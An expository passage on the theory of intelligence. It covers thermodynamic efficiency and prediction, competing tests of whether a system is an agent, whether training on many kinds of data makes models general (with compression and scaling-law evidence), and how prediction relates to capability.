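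Still and colleagues conclude that any system that keeps a memory and runs as efficiently as possible has to be predictive. The last row of the table weakens this as a physical argument for intelligence, because a system with no memory wastes nothing. Still (2017) makes the same point about engines that run on information in *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations*, where keeping no information is one of the optimal solutions at a single temperature. Useless memory therefore makes a system less efficient, but thermodynamics doesn't require a system to have any memory. The best predictor also isn't necessarily the most efficient system. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) describes sensors that respond slowly, dissipate energy, and predict the future of a signal better than sensors that track it perfectly.

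A billion perfect memories of the alternating source, each updating a billion times a second, would together lose only about a thousandth of a watt this way, so the relation hardly affects how people build computers today. It matters much more for molecular machines, some of which run at close to 100% efficiency.

Agents don't meet the condition of having no effect on the signal, because their actions change what they observe next. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when actions affect later observations. They consider an agent that extracts energy from its surroundings by receiving orderly symbols and sending out random ones. The most energy it can extract per round, in units of k_B T ln 2, is the uncertainty its memory leaves about the action it has just taken, minus the uncertainty its memory leaves about the next observation.

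If an agent's actions can't influence what it observes, only predictive agents reach maximum efficiency, but this can fail when there is feedback. In the simplest example, action 0 always leads to observation 0, while action 1 leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that remembers its actions predicts as well as possible, but it can't extract any energy because it has no uncertainty about what it did. An agent that picks action 0 about 71% of the time and then forgets its choice has 0.87 bits of uncertainty about the action and 0.60 about the observation, and gains the difference, 0.27. The most efficient agent therefore has to forget something that would help it predict, so the rule that efficient systems must be predictive holds for certain passive observers but not for agents in general.

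Thermodynamics doesn't determine what memory is for, either. Still's 2017 paper uses a box that contains a single gas particle, with a partition in the middle. Someone who knows which half the particle is in can extract work by letting the partition slide towards the empty half. A record of which third of the box it is in takes more energy to make and is less useful, because a particle in the middle third could be on either side. Left or right is the relevant fact because of the machine that will use it. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, meets the same limit when trying to define intelligence by useful information per unit of energy. That definition needs a standard of success to determine what is useful, and Djordjevic accepts that physics alone doesn't supply one.

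### Goals as short descriptions of behaviour

Defining agents by their objectives is difficult because some objective fits any behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20° whatever happens. We can say that its goal is to set the room to 20°, but we can also say that a rock has the goal of rolling down the hill. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have faced a formal version of this problem since the 1990s. A reward that is zero whatever happens is consistent with every possible behaviour, because no action is then worse than any other.

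Dennett's way out is to ask whether talk of goals earns its keep. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, and the *design stance* uses what it was built to do. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out what such an agent would do. For a falling stone, the physical stance wins easily. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't tell us why the stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do. For a person hailing a taxi, nobody could do the physics, and "she wants to get home" works very well. (Sutton's test for whether a system has a goal is a version of this.)

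Dennett's "useful" is vague, and Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced it with a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* explanation lists how the system reacts to each situation. An *agent* explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually does what is best for reaching it. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes's rule gives

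P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a small robot makes 20 moves, and on each one it can go straight on, turn left, turn right or turn back. It might be heading for any of four places, so naming its goal takes 2 bits. Stating how it reacts to one situation also takes 2 bits, because there are four possible moves. If an explanation gives probability 0.9 to each move the robot makes, encoding all 20 moves takes another 3 bits.

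On Monday the robot takes the shortest route to the door. The goal explanation takes 2 + 3 = 5 bits. The route passes through eight kinds of situation, so the list of reactions takes 16 + 3 = 19 bits, which is 14 more. Each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so the odds are 2¹⁴ to 1, or about 16,000 to 1, that the robot is an agent.

On Tuesday the robot goes round and round a square. Two reactions are enough to explain this ("if there is a wall ahead, turn right; otherwise go straight on"), and the total is 4 + 3 = 7 bits. No goal explains it well. Suppose the best goal fits only half of the moves. Even if the observer assumes that the robot gets its moves right half the time, which is the most favourable assumption, the moves take 36 bits and the total is 38. The odds are now about two billion to one that the robot is a device.

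Describing a thermostat by its goal works about as well as describing it by its mechanism, because the goal "keep the room close to the setting" and the rule "heat the room if it is colder than the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes any sense.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving round a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method gave odds of more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. The odds of an agent rose to almost 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because even a clumsy route to a hard-to-reach place is difficult to explain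 without a goal. Random movement was hard to explain either way, and the method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

One of their trajectories is more troubling, because the same motion can favor either explanation, depending on what the observer assumes about agents. The triangle heads for one balloon, changes course before it arrives, and goes to another. The odds are hundreds of trillions to one in favor of an agent if the observer allows for agents that change their minds, but about a trillion to one in favor of a device if the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout.

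This method measures agency by code length. A system counts as an agent if naming an objective compresses its behaviour better than listing its reactions. The result depends on how much computing the observer can do. A Solomonoff inductor, for example, considers every program, no matter how long it takes to run, so its list of possible devices includes a general-purpose planner that can be given a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that planner to the description, however long the behaviour goes on, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed number of bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising explanations for computing time as well, but they then have to penalise agent explanations separately, because the planning in those explanations isn't counted and everything would otherwise look like an agent.

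The fixed limit suggests that part of what we call agency is a convenience for observers who can't simulate everything. Observers like us have to take computing time into account, so the limit is no reason to stop describing systems in terms of goals.

### What a system would do if its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* objects that a compression test considers only what a system actually does. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. The rock is a poor example, because "it stays where it is" is an even shorter explanation, so the Bayesian comparison would call it a device. A complicated mechanism that happened to do the right thing would be a better example. The compression test also reveals little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because a description of that choice is already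 as short as it can be.

*Discovering Agents* proposes a criterion other than compression: agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this criterion, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The criterion excludes a rock in a pipe, since the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

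The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it heads right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it heads left.

If the ice becomes so bad that the mouse goes where it intends only a quarter of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will start heading left in order to slide right. A clockwork mouse that always heads right behaved identically before the change, but it will keep heading right.

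These experiments can also identify the objective. Suppose the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it was going to the right-hand square only to get the cheese. If it still adjusts to reach that square, it wanted to be there for some other reason. This method has an advantage over the intentional stance because the observer doesn't have to guess the goal beforehand.

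Thermostats fail this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. *Discovering Agents* treats most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy can't adapt because it is frozen. A single bacterium would probably fail most such tests too. If sugar became poisonous, the bacterium would keep swimming towards it, although its species might evolve to avoid sugar.

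The test in *Discovering Agents* conflicts directly with the Bayesian comparison. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, running without its search component. The network only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of it than a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights. So it is very probably an agent on their test, while a frozen network of this sort generally isn't one on the test in *Discovering Agents*. Both verdicts lead to good predictions. In an ordinary game, we should expect the network to play like someone trying to win. If we changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, we should expect it to keep playing for more territory and lose.

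A weakness of the counterfactual test is that the system needs information about the change. The mouse can learn about the ice by slipping on it, but there is no way to inform a thermostat of a change. For a chess program that searches through possible moves, changing the stored rules might count as informing the program or as rewriting it. The problem is smaller for recent AI systems, because people can describe a change to them in words. A language model with frozen weights can pass the test if it plays differently when told that the rules have changed, so frozen weights don't by themselves rule out agency.

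### Looking inside, and having something at stake

The accounts so far treat the system as a black box. *Discovering Agents* also mentions the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that we need to look at the system's cognition. Ngo distinguishes the goal a system was selected or designed to do well at from a goal the system itself has. Insects, for example, contribute to elaborate societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, without understanding what those instincts achieve. A system can also pursue a goal badly, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to that goal. Dennett's intentional stance works well on people because we already know roughly what they want, but we don't know that about a neural network with a trillion parameters.

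Ngo therefore lists six abilities that make up goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees:

- understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- considering a wide range of plans, including long ones
- choosing between plans by their results
- caring about effects that are distant or far in the future
- acting as a unified whole
- changing plans when circumstances change

A pocket calculator has none of them. A satellite navigation system has a little of the third and perhaps of some others, because it picks routes by expected travel time and reroutes drivers around traffic jams.

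This could settle cases that behaviour leaves open. If the AlphaGo network internally works through possible continuations and compares how they end, it resembles the chess program more than the insect. But each of the six abilities leaves room for interpretation, as *Discovering Agents* remarks. Together they also describe a much stronger kind of agency than a thermostat or a bacterium could have. Looking for a goal stored inside the system isn't straightforward either. Ngo doubts that we can say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

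Some theorists look for the objective in what a system needs. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose in *Defining Agency* that an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They think that even protocells, simple chemical precursors of living cells, can qualify, and that an agent doesn't have to be alive. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes goals as replacing equilibria in such systems. A cup of tea reaches equilibrium when it cools to room temperature and then stays there, but a bacterium has to keep working to avoid equilibrium because it would die if it reached it.

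This gives the bacterium an objective that doesn't depend on an observer, because it falls apart if it stops finding food. A flame also keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't regulate how it does so, so the definition needs the word "adaptively" to exclude it. The thermostat fails the definition because it will last just as long in a cold room as in a warm one, and the chess program fails for the same reason.

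That last verdict is hard to accept as a general rule. A chess program beats people by anticipating and blocking their plans, and it would be unreasonable to deny that it is pursuing a win just because losing does it no harm. Chai and Railton are more permissive. They note that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, but they count these systems as agents because the systems form their own plans and subgoals. Self-maintenance also explains too little of what living things do. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn and die isn't maintaining itself, and neither is a person who spends a free evening on a crossword. At most, survival explains how the first objectives arose. Chai and Railton give a similar account, in which the earliest agents had to be able to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce, and flexible intelligence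 developed from there.

### If objectives are partly in the eye of the observer

Abel and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices. They start from four conditions, based largely on the 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in light of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a choice the observer must make first, and they call the set of choices a *reference frame*.

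It can be unclear where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person feeling their way with a stick, which could be counted as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The same question arises for the random-number generator in a program that learns by trial and error. A bird flapping its wings seems clearly to be the source of its own movement, unlike a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball, but a formal test of this gives different answers depending on which variables we include. *Discovering Agents* notes that its own method has the same limitation. If we left the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the method would identify the mouse's position as its goal. In a common reinforcement learning design, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. The method finds two agents with different objectives in this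 design, but only one when the model has fewer variables. Whether a system adapts also depends on which part of it we consider, since a thermostat's output changes all the time while its rule never does.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say they have neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof, so there is not yet an equivalent of the equations that let physicists convert between frames. In physics, two observers can disagree about how fast a car is going but agree about whether it hits another car. The interesting question is what observers in different frames would still agree on about agency.

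The tests would agree on quite a lot. The table shows how three of them apply to the five systems introduced at the start, and some entries are matters of judgement.

| | Does a goal give the shorter explanation? | Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | Does it actively maintain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | About even | No, but its designers would | No |
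| Bacterium | Probably | Mostly not, but its species might | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, if it searches using the new rules | No |
| Stored weights | No | No | No |

The rock and the stored file fail every test, and the other three get mixed results. Each test has an answer, and people who disagree about the word "agent" can still agree on every entry in the table. They mostly disagree about which of the tested properties the word should refer to.

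Abel and colleagues also overstate their case when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Some frames lead to much better predictions than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as a way to choose. Describing a rock as trying to convince us that it is a rock doesn't help us predict anything about it. But if we describe a chess program as trying to win, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen in a position that neither we nor the program have seen before.

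The definition of an agent still holds if "objective" is relative to a stated boundary, a timescale and a range of possible goals. Asking whether a thermostat is an agent without stating these is like asking whether a program is intelligent without specifying a body of data. Considered on its own over an afternoon, the thermostat is just a switch, but the thermostat and the company that makes it, considered together over ten years, pursue the goal of warm rooms quite competently.

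For most practical purposes, the counterfactual question matters more than the others because it concerns what will happen when someone interferes with the system. The homeowner and the repairer may never agree about whether the thermostat wants the room to be warm, but they can both work out what it will do if someone connects it to a cooler.

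## Does predicting many kinds of data make a system general?

PNG compresses pictures and FLAC compresses sound recordings, and each does badly on most other data. A large AI model can handle text, code, pictures and speech. Generality is the breadth of kinds of data, or of tasks, on which a system does well. One explanation for the generality of recent models is that their developers trained them to predict many kinds of data. The compression definition suggests an argument for this:

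1. A system's intelligence is relative to a body of data.
2. A wide body of data contains regularities that recur in several of its parts, and the shortest description states each of them only once.
3. A system with limited memory that predicts the whole body well must therefore store models that apply to many of its parts.
4. Models that apply to many parts of a wide body will also apply to data and tasks outside it, so the system is general.

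The opening step is true by definition. The others depend on what the data have in common and on how the system learns.

### Two tide tables

Suppose a harbour's tide table takes 1,000 bits to describe: 300 for the motions of the Moon and the Sun, and 700 for the shape of the local coast. A second harbour's table also takes 1,000 bits, with the same split. Describing the two tables separately takes 2,000 bits, but describing them together takes 1,700 (300 + 700 + 700), because the astronomy needs describing only once.

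Data from ten harbours takes 10,000 bits if each harbour is compressed separately and 7,300 if they share the astronomy. An eleventh harbour adds 1,000 bits for a system that starts from nothing and 700 for one that already has the astronomy. This 300-bit saving is a good measure of how much learning about some harbours helps a system predict another. A collection of chess games that takes 1,000 bits on its own still takes 1,000 after any number of harbours, because astronomy doesn't help predict chess moves.

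Whether a memory limit forces a system to find the common part depends on the size of the limit. With 2,000 bits or more, a system can store both tables separately and never discover that they have anything in common. With at least 1,700 bits but fewer than 2,000, it can predict both harbours perfectly only by storing at least some of the astronomy once. With fewer than 1,700, it can't predict both perfectly. So the argument's third step is correct for a system that predicts perfectly and has a memory limit in the middle range. Real systems predict imperfectly, and training may fail to find a way to save memory even when one exists.

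A system also needn't remember what it can look up. If every tide table came with an almanac, a model could learn to read the almanac instead of learning astronomy. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found something similar in language models. They trained models on the same total amount of text from long books, but varied how much text a model could see at once. Scores on questions the models had to answer from memory rose as this window grew to about 2,048 tokens, then fell.

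Uzunoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents accompanying each question. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when they later had helpful documents, and worse when they had none. They conclude that models store less information in their weights when the training input already supplies it. Predicting a wide range of data well is therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge when each piece of data comes with a lot of helpful context.

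### A bundle of specialists

A simple program could check whether a file contains tide records or chess games and pass it to one of two separate predictors. It would predict both kinds of data well, even though the predictors shared nothing. Its makers could add predictors for weather, music and tax returns, and the program would become quite general by the definition above. But it would have no advantage on any kind of data its makers hadn't planned for.

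Code length can reveal that a system is a bundle of separate specialists only if the kinds of data it predicts have something in common. Separate specialists need 300 bits more than the joint description for the two harbours, but for a harbour and a chess collection they need no more than the joint description, apart from a few bits to identify the file. Experiments are needed to find out how much real kinds of data have in common.

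A single neural network can perform much like a bundle of specialised ones. For *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on 165 gigabytes of raw text, images or audio, or on mixtures of these. They tested the networks on a gigabyte of each kind from new sources, and counted the network's size as part of the compressed file. The best one shrank audio to 49% of its size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Networks trained on all three kinds compressed each almost as well as networks trained on that kind alone, despite training on only a third as much of it.

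This apparent generality was limited, because the networks failed to beat standard compressors on any kind of data missing from their training. Adding other kinds of data to the training didn't improve compression of the original kind either. A network trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus 82.5 gigabytes of images or audio. If text and images had shared much that these networks could use, training on the larger mixture should have led to much better text compression. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues limit this conclusion to networks of the size they tested, which had at most about 20 million parameters.

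### No free lunch

No learner can do well on all possible data. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged equally over all possible problems, every learner has the same accuracy on unseen examples, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions. To see why, suppose a predictor has seen ABABAB and must guess the next symbol. Of all the strings that begin this way, as many continue with A as with B, so guessing A, guessing B and tossing a coin are equally good on average. A related theorem shows that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

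These no-free-lunch theorems would be a serious problem for general prediction if all possible data occurred equally often. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real-world data isn't distributed this way. At most about one string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more, whatever the strings' length, so an average over all possible data is almost entirely an average over noise.

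They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, stated in terms of compression. If the labels in a data set are random, almost certainly no model can save many more bits than its own description takes up. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a 1,000-bit model would need about 0.999 bits per label, because it could store only about a thousand labels and would do no better than chance on the rest.

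Real data sets are very different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of photographs and of many kinds of tables, and usually needed far fewer bits than a plain list would take, even after counting the bits needed to describe the network. They also trained networks designed for photographs on tables of data such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. Although the tables have no spatial pattern, the networks learned from them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error rate for new rows.

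This is a convincing answer to the no-free-lunch objection, but it doesn't fully support the argument for generality. One learning method can work on many kinds of data because they are all fairly simple and the method favours simple explanations. It doesn't follow that learning one kind makes another easier to learn. A single network could learn tides and chess by the same method and still store two unrelated models.

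Mazor and colleagues used the source that puts its seed last to show that, if one-way functions exist, compressibility isn't quite enough for learning either.

### Universality and the reference machine

The simplicity of data or an environment depends on the reference machine. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the machine changes the bound on its total errors by a fixed amount. For an agent, a bad choice of machine can do permanent damage, as Leike and Hutter proved for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

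For any policy, however foolish, one can construct a machine on which a certain trap has a short program. The trap behaves like the ordinary world as long as the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever does anything else, it gets no reward from then on. Suppose AIXI gives the trap a probability of 99% and expects the foolish policy to earn 2% of the maximum reward. Deviating has at most a 1% chance of earning anything, so its expected reward is at most 1% of the maximum, and AIXI keeps to the policy. While it does, the trap and the ordinary world produce identical observations, so the 99% never changes.

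A different machine makes all policies look equally good. Every program on it begins with a key that scrambles the agent's actions, and all keys are equally likely. AIXI can't predict what any action will do, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. This works only for an agent with a limited lifespan, because the key has to cover the whole lifespan.

These constructions also undermine the Legg–Hutter measure, which gives more weight to simpler environments. If the two-lever world from earlier gains a third environment, which gives a reward of 1 to an agent that waits on both turns and 0 to any other, that environment has a weight of 1/2 on a machine that describes it in a single bit. The policy of always waiting, which previously scored 0, then scores 0.5, well above the old best policy's 0.141. Leike and Hutter show that, with a suitable machine, any policy that a program can carry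 out gets close to the maximum score, while an AIXI built for a different machine can get close to the minimum.

An obvious remedy is to insist on a natural machine. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike considers requiring that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Changing the agent is more promising. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, for instance by *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. In the example with the trap, the agent would pick the ordinary world about 1% of the time and so would eventually find out whether the trap exists. (If it does, the discovery costs the agent all its future reward.)

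Whether an agent counts as universally intelligent depends on the choice of reference machine, and changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Prediction depends much less on this choice, because a passive predictor keeps receiving data that correct its early mistakes, while an agent with a bad starting point may never collect the data it needs. This is a good reason to judge a system's breadth on a stated body of data instead of on all computable environments.

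In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, Franz (2015) proposed a measure of generality that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of data. A tester runs every program up to some short length, with a time limit, and collects the outputs. The tester then checks how close a compressor comes to finding the shortest program for each output. If the shortest program for a 1,000-bit string takes 200 bits and the compressor finds one of 400, it scores (1,000 − 400) / (1,000 − 200), or 0.75. When the compressor's average score gets close to 1, the tester allows longer programs.

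A compressor that did well on this test would have a better claim to being general than one that does well on three file formats. Franz points out that the Lempel–Ziv method, which zip programs use, fails even on some simple sequences whose pattern changes along the way. However, the test starts with very short programs, where the choice of machine matters most. It also counts performance on the output of every short program, whether or not that output resembles anything in the world.

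### Text models that compress pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues provide striking evidence that predicting many kinds of data makes a system general. They used Chinchilla, a family of Google DeepMind language models trained on text, to compress one gigabyte of photographs and one gigabyte of recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Photographs | Speech | Photographs, counting the model |
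|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 58.5% | – | 58.5% |
| FLAC | – | 30.3% | – |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 215.8% | 228.2% | 216.5% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 24.9% | 262.2% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 54.7% | 23.6% | 1,454.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,048.0% |

(The paper's abstract has lower figures for the largest model, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

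The largest model beat both specialised formats on kinds of data it had almost certainly never seen. Some pictures or recordings might have been on the web as text, though Delétang and colleagues think this unlikely. The small Wikipedia network more than doubled the size of the files.

The models' weights stayed fixed during the test, so any adjustment to pictures or sound had to happen within each stretch of 2,048 bytes. The models probably gained from text a general ability to pick up patterns from a short sample. A collection of specialized models couldn't do this, but the result doesn't show that the models had learned from books what pictures look like.

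Counting the model's size reverses the result. The largest model takes up 140 gigabytes, so together with the compressed photographs it occupies about 140 times as much space as the originals. It saves about 0.105 gigabytes per gigabyte of photographs compared with PNG, so it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of them to make up for its size. But the joint-code argument also applies to the model's size, which counts only once if the same copy compresses text and speech as well. With the general-purpose compressor LZMA2 as the baseline for text, the model would make up for its size after compressing about 400 gigabytes of each kind of data.

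The specialised formats were also a rather low standard. The photographs were small greyscale patches, and LZMA2, which isn't designed for images, did slightly better on them than PNG, compressing them to 57.9% of their original size. The speech result has held up less well. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) point out that the earlier tests used 8-bit audio, which is too poor for almost any practical use. They tested the text-trained Llama 2 on 12 collections of music, speech, birdsong and sound effects, most of them at higher quality, and FLAC did better on 11. On 16-bit speech, FLAC made the files 1.74 times smaller, compared with 1.64 times for Llama 2.

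Llama 2 was handicapped because it processed less than a tenth of a second of sound at a time. It was also a 2023 model, so we can learn little from the test about current ones. Still, the claim that text models compress sound better than software made for sound was too strong. Training one network on many audio collections worked much better. Long and colleagues trained a single network of the same size on all 12 collections, and it compressed them about as well as networks trained on each collection separately.

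### When kinds of data help each other

A more direct way to look for shared regularities is to train models on two kinds of data, separately and together, and compare their losses. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, running over 250 experiments with text, speech, images, code, molecules and two paired kinds, such as images with captions. They counted two data sets as different kinds if a model trained on one had more than three times the perplexity on the other. By this standard, whether a system has learned one kind of data or two depends partly on the chosen threshold.

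They describe the loss from joint training on equal amounts of two kinds with this formula:

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. C is the largest possible gain from what the two kinds of data have in common. For the two tide tables, C would be 150 bits per table, since the average falls from 1,000 to 850. The last two terms are the penalty for competition, because both kinds share the same limited network and training. Joint training helps when C is larger than this penalty, which shrinks as N and D grow.

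Aghajanyan and colleagues used the formula to predict that, for speech and text, a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens would reach the break-even point with the least compute. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on slightly more data, and it did better than separate models of speech and text. This strongly supports the joint-code argument, because they predicted the break-even point before they trained the model.

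Results from a larger mixture are less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained 268 models of up to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and audio, and estimated how much each kind of data changes the value of the others. In the table, a negative number means the added data interferes.

| Added data | Effect on text | Effect on images | Effect on audio |
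|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Audio | about 0 | about 0 | – |

A token's worth is e raised to the power of the number times the added data's share of the mixture. In an equal mixture of text and images, a text token is worth e^(−0.56 × 0.5), or about 76% of a token in a text-only run. Mixing also reduces the model's effective capacity. When audio makes up a tenth of the mixture, the model predicts audio as if it had only 19% of its parameters. For text, the figure is 66%.

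Khandelwal and colleagues also split the loss on images into two parts. Text made it harder to predict a picture from its caption but easier to predict a caption from its picture. Captions are themselves text, so some of that help probably comes from knowing English rather than from sharing between words and pictures.

The two scaling laws conflict less than they seem to. The largest model in the table's experiments was less than a third of the size at which speech and text stopped competing. The newer formula also gives each kind of data a fixed minimum loss, whatever else is in the mixture, so it has no term for what C measures, a reduction in loss that would remain even with unlimited data and an unlimited model. Developers can use the formula to predict a mixture's effect on loss at a given size, but it can't rule out that the kinds of data have a lot in common. Khandelwal and colleagues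 warn that their numbers depend on how they turned images and sound into tokens.

Mixing kinds of data can also bring benefits that don't show up in an average loss. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that models trained on text and other kinds of data did about as well on text tasks overall as models trained on the same amount of text alone, and did better on spatial reasoning.

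Different kinds of text can likewise help or harm performance. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimates how strongly each kind of training text speeds up or slows down progress on three tests: programming, school mathematics and following instructions. Mathematical text helped on all three, and its coefficient for programming (1.34) was well above that of code itself (0.47). Code also helped on all three, while books had the most negative effect on each. Encyclopedia articles helped with mathematics (0.24) but hurt programming (−0.69). The runs that checked these estimates used models of at most 150 million parameters, so the numbers may not apply to large models. But we should expect this pattern if mathematics and code share a lot of structure that novels don't have.

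### One factor behind many scores

Test scores are another kind of evidence. If systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a single *general factor* can account for much of the variation in their scores. Psychologists found such a factor in people more than a century ago. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives the correlation between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, as 0.72. A single factor would then account for 86% of the variation in those two scores, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. The essay compares this with the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. It argues that the same pattern holds across species and AI models, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3 on both parts of the SAT.

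The comparison with strength is a good defence of "intelligence" as a useful word, because it makes sense to call one person stronger than another even though strength is not a single substance. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the abilities share a mechanism. Health and training strengthen people's arms and legs together, although these are separate sets of muscles. The essay notes that schooling and nutrition similarly affect many mental abilities.

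For AI models, an even more obvious common cause is the developer's budget. If ten companies each built a bundle of 20 unrelated specialists and divided their money equally among the 20, the richest company would have the best specialist on every test, and the poorest would have the worst. A single factor would then explain nearly all of the variation in scores, even though no specialist had learned anything from another.

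A general factor in benchmark scores would therefore show that progress has been broad, which helps us choose a model or forecast what the next one will do. To find out whether abilities depend on shared models, researchers have to change one part of the training and measure how scores on other tasks change. Evidence of this kind includes the effect of training with mathematical text on programming scores and the effect of training with speech on text scores.

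### When generality follows

Predicting many kinds of data doesn't by itself make a system general in the sense that matters most, which is being good at kinds it hasn't met. It does so under four conditions:

- The kinds of data have regularities in common, and these save enough bits to be worth learning.
- The system is large enough to learn them, but doesn't have so much memory that separate models would serve it just as well.
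- Its input doesn't supply the shared information every time, so the system has to store it.
- The new data have the same regularities.

In the experiments, small networks shared almost nothing between text, images and sound, and the clearest gains came from large ones. This condition about size is the most surprising. On a simple reading of the argument, the systems with the least memory should share the most, because they have the least room to store anything twice. A plausible explanation is that small networks fill up with simple local patterns, such as common letter pairs in text and similar neighbouring pixels in images, which have little to do with each other. The things text and images have in common, such as facts about objects, may take much more capacity to learn. The large models had usually seen more data as well, so their size may not be the whole explanation.

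The last condition is the hardest to check in advance but easy to test afterwards. The test is to leave one kind of data out of training, then compare how many bits the trained system and an untrained system need to encode it. A system that has learned the astronomy behind tides from a hundred harbours will save 300 bits on the next harbour, but it may save none on the water level of a mountain lake, which depends mostly on rain and melting snow.

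## Does better prediction mean greater capability?

A model that encodes new data in fewer bits predicts it better by definition, but we have to test whether it also writes better programs or proves harder theorems. As in the example of the leaves and the traffic light, the tokens that decide whether a piece of work succeeds are often a small part of it, so an average code length might not show how well the model predicts them.

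Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens. Ten are decisive, and the model gives the right choice at each a probability of 0.1. The other 990 are routine, and small mistakes there do no harm. The table compares two ways to improve the model. One raises the probability of the right choice at each decisive token to 0.5, and the other saves 0.05 bits on every routine token.

| Improvement | Bits saved over the proof | Chance of getting all ten decisive tokens right |
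|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Decisive tokens | 23 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Routine tokens | 50 | 1 in 10 billion |

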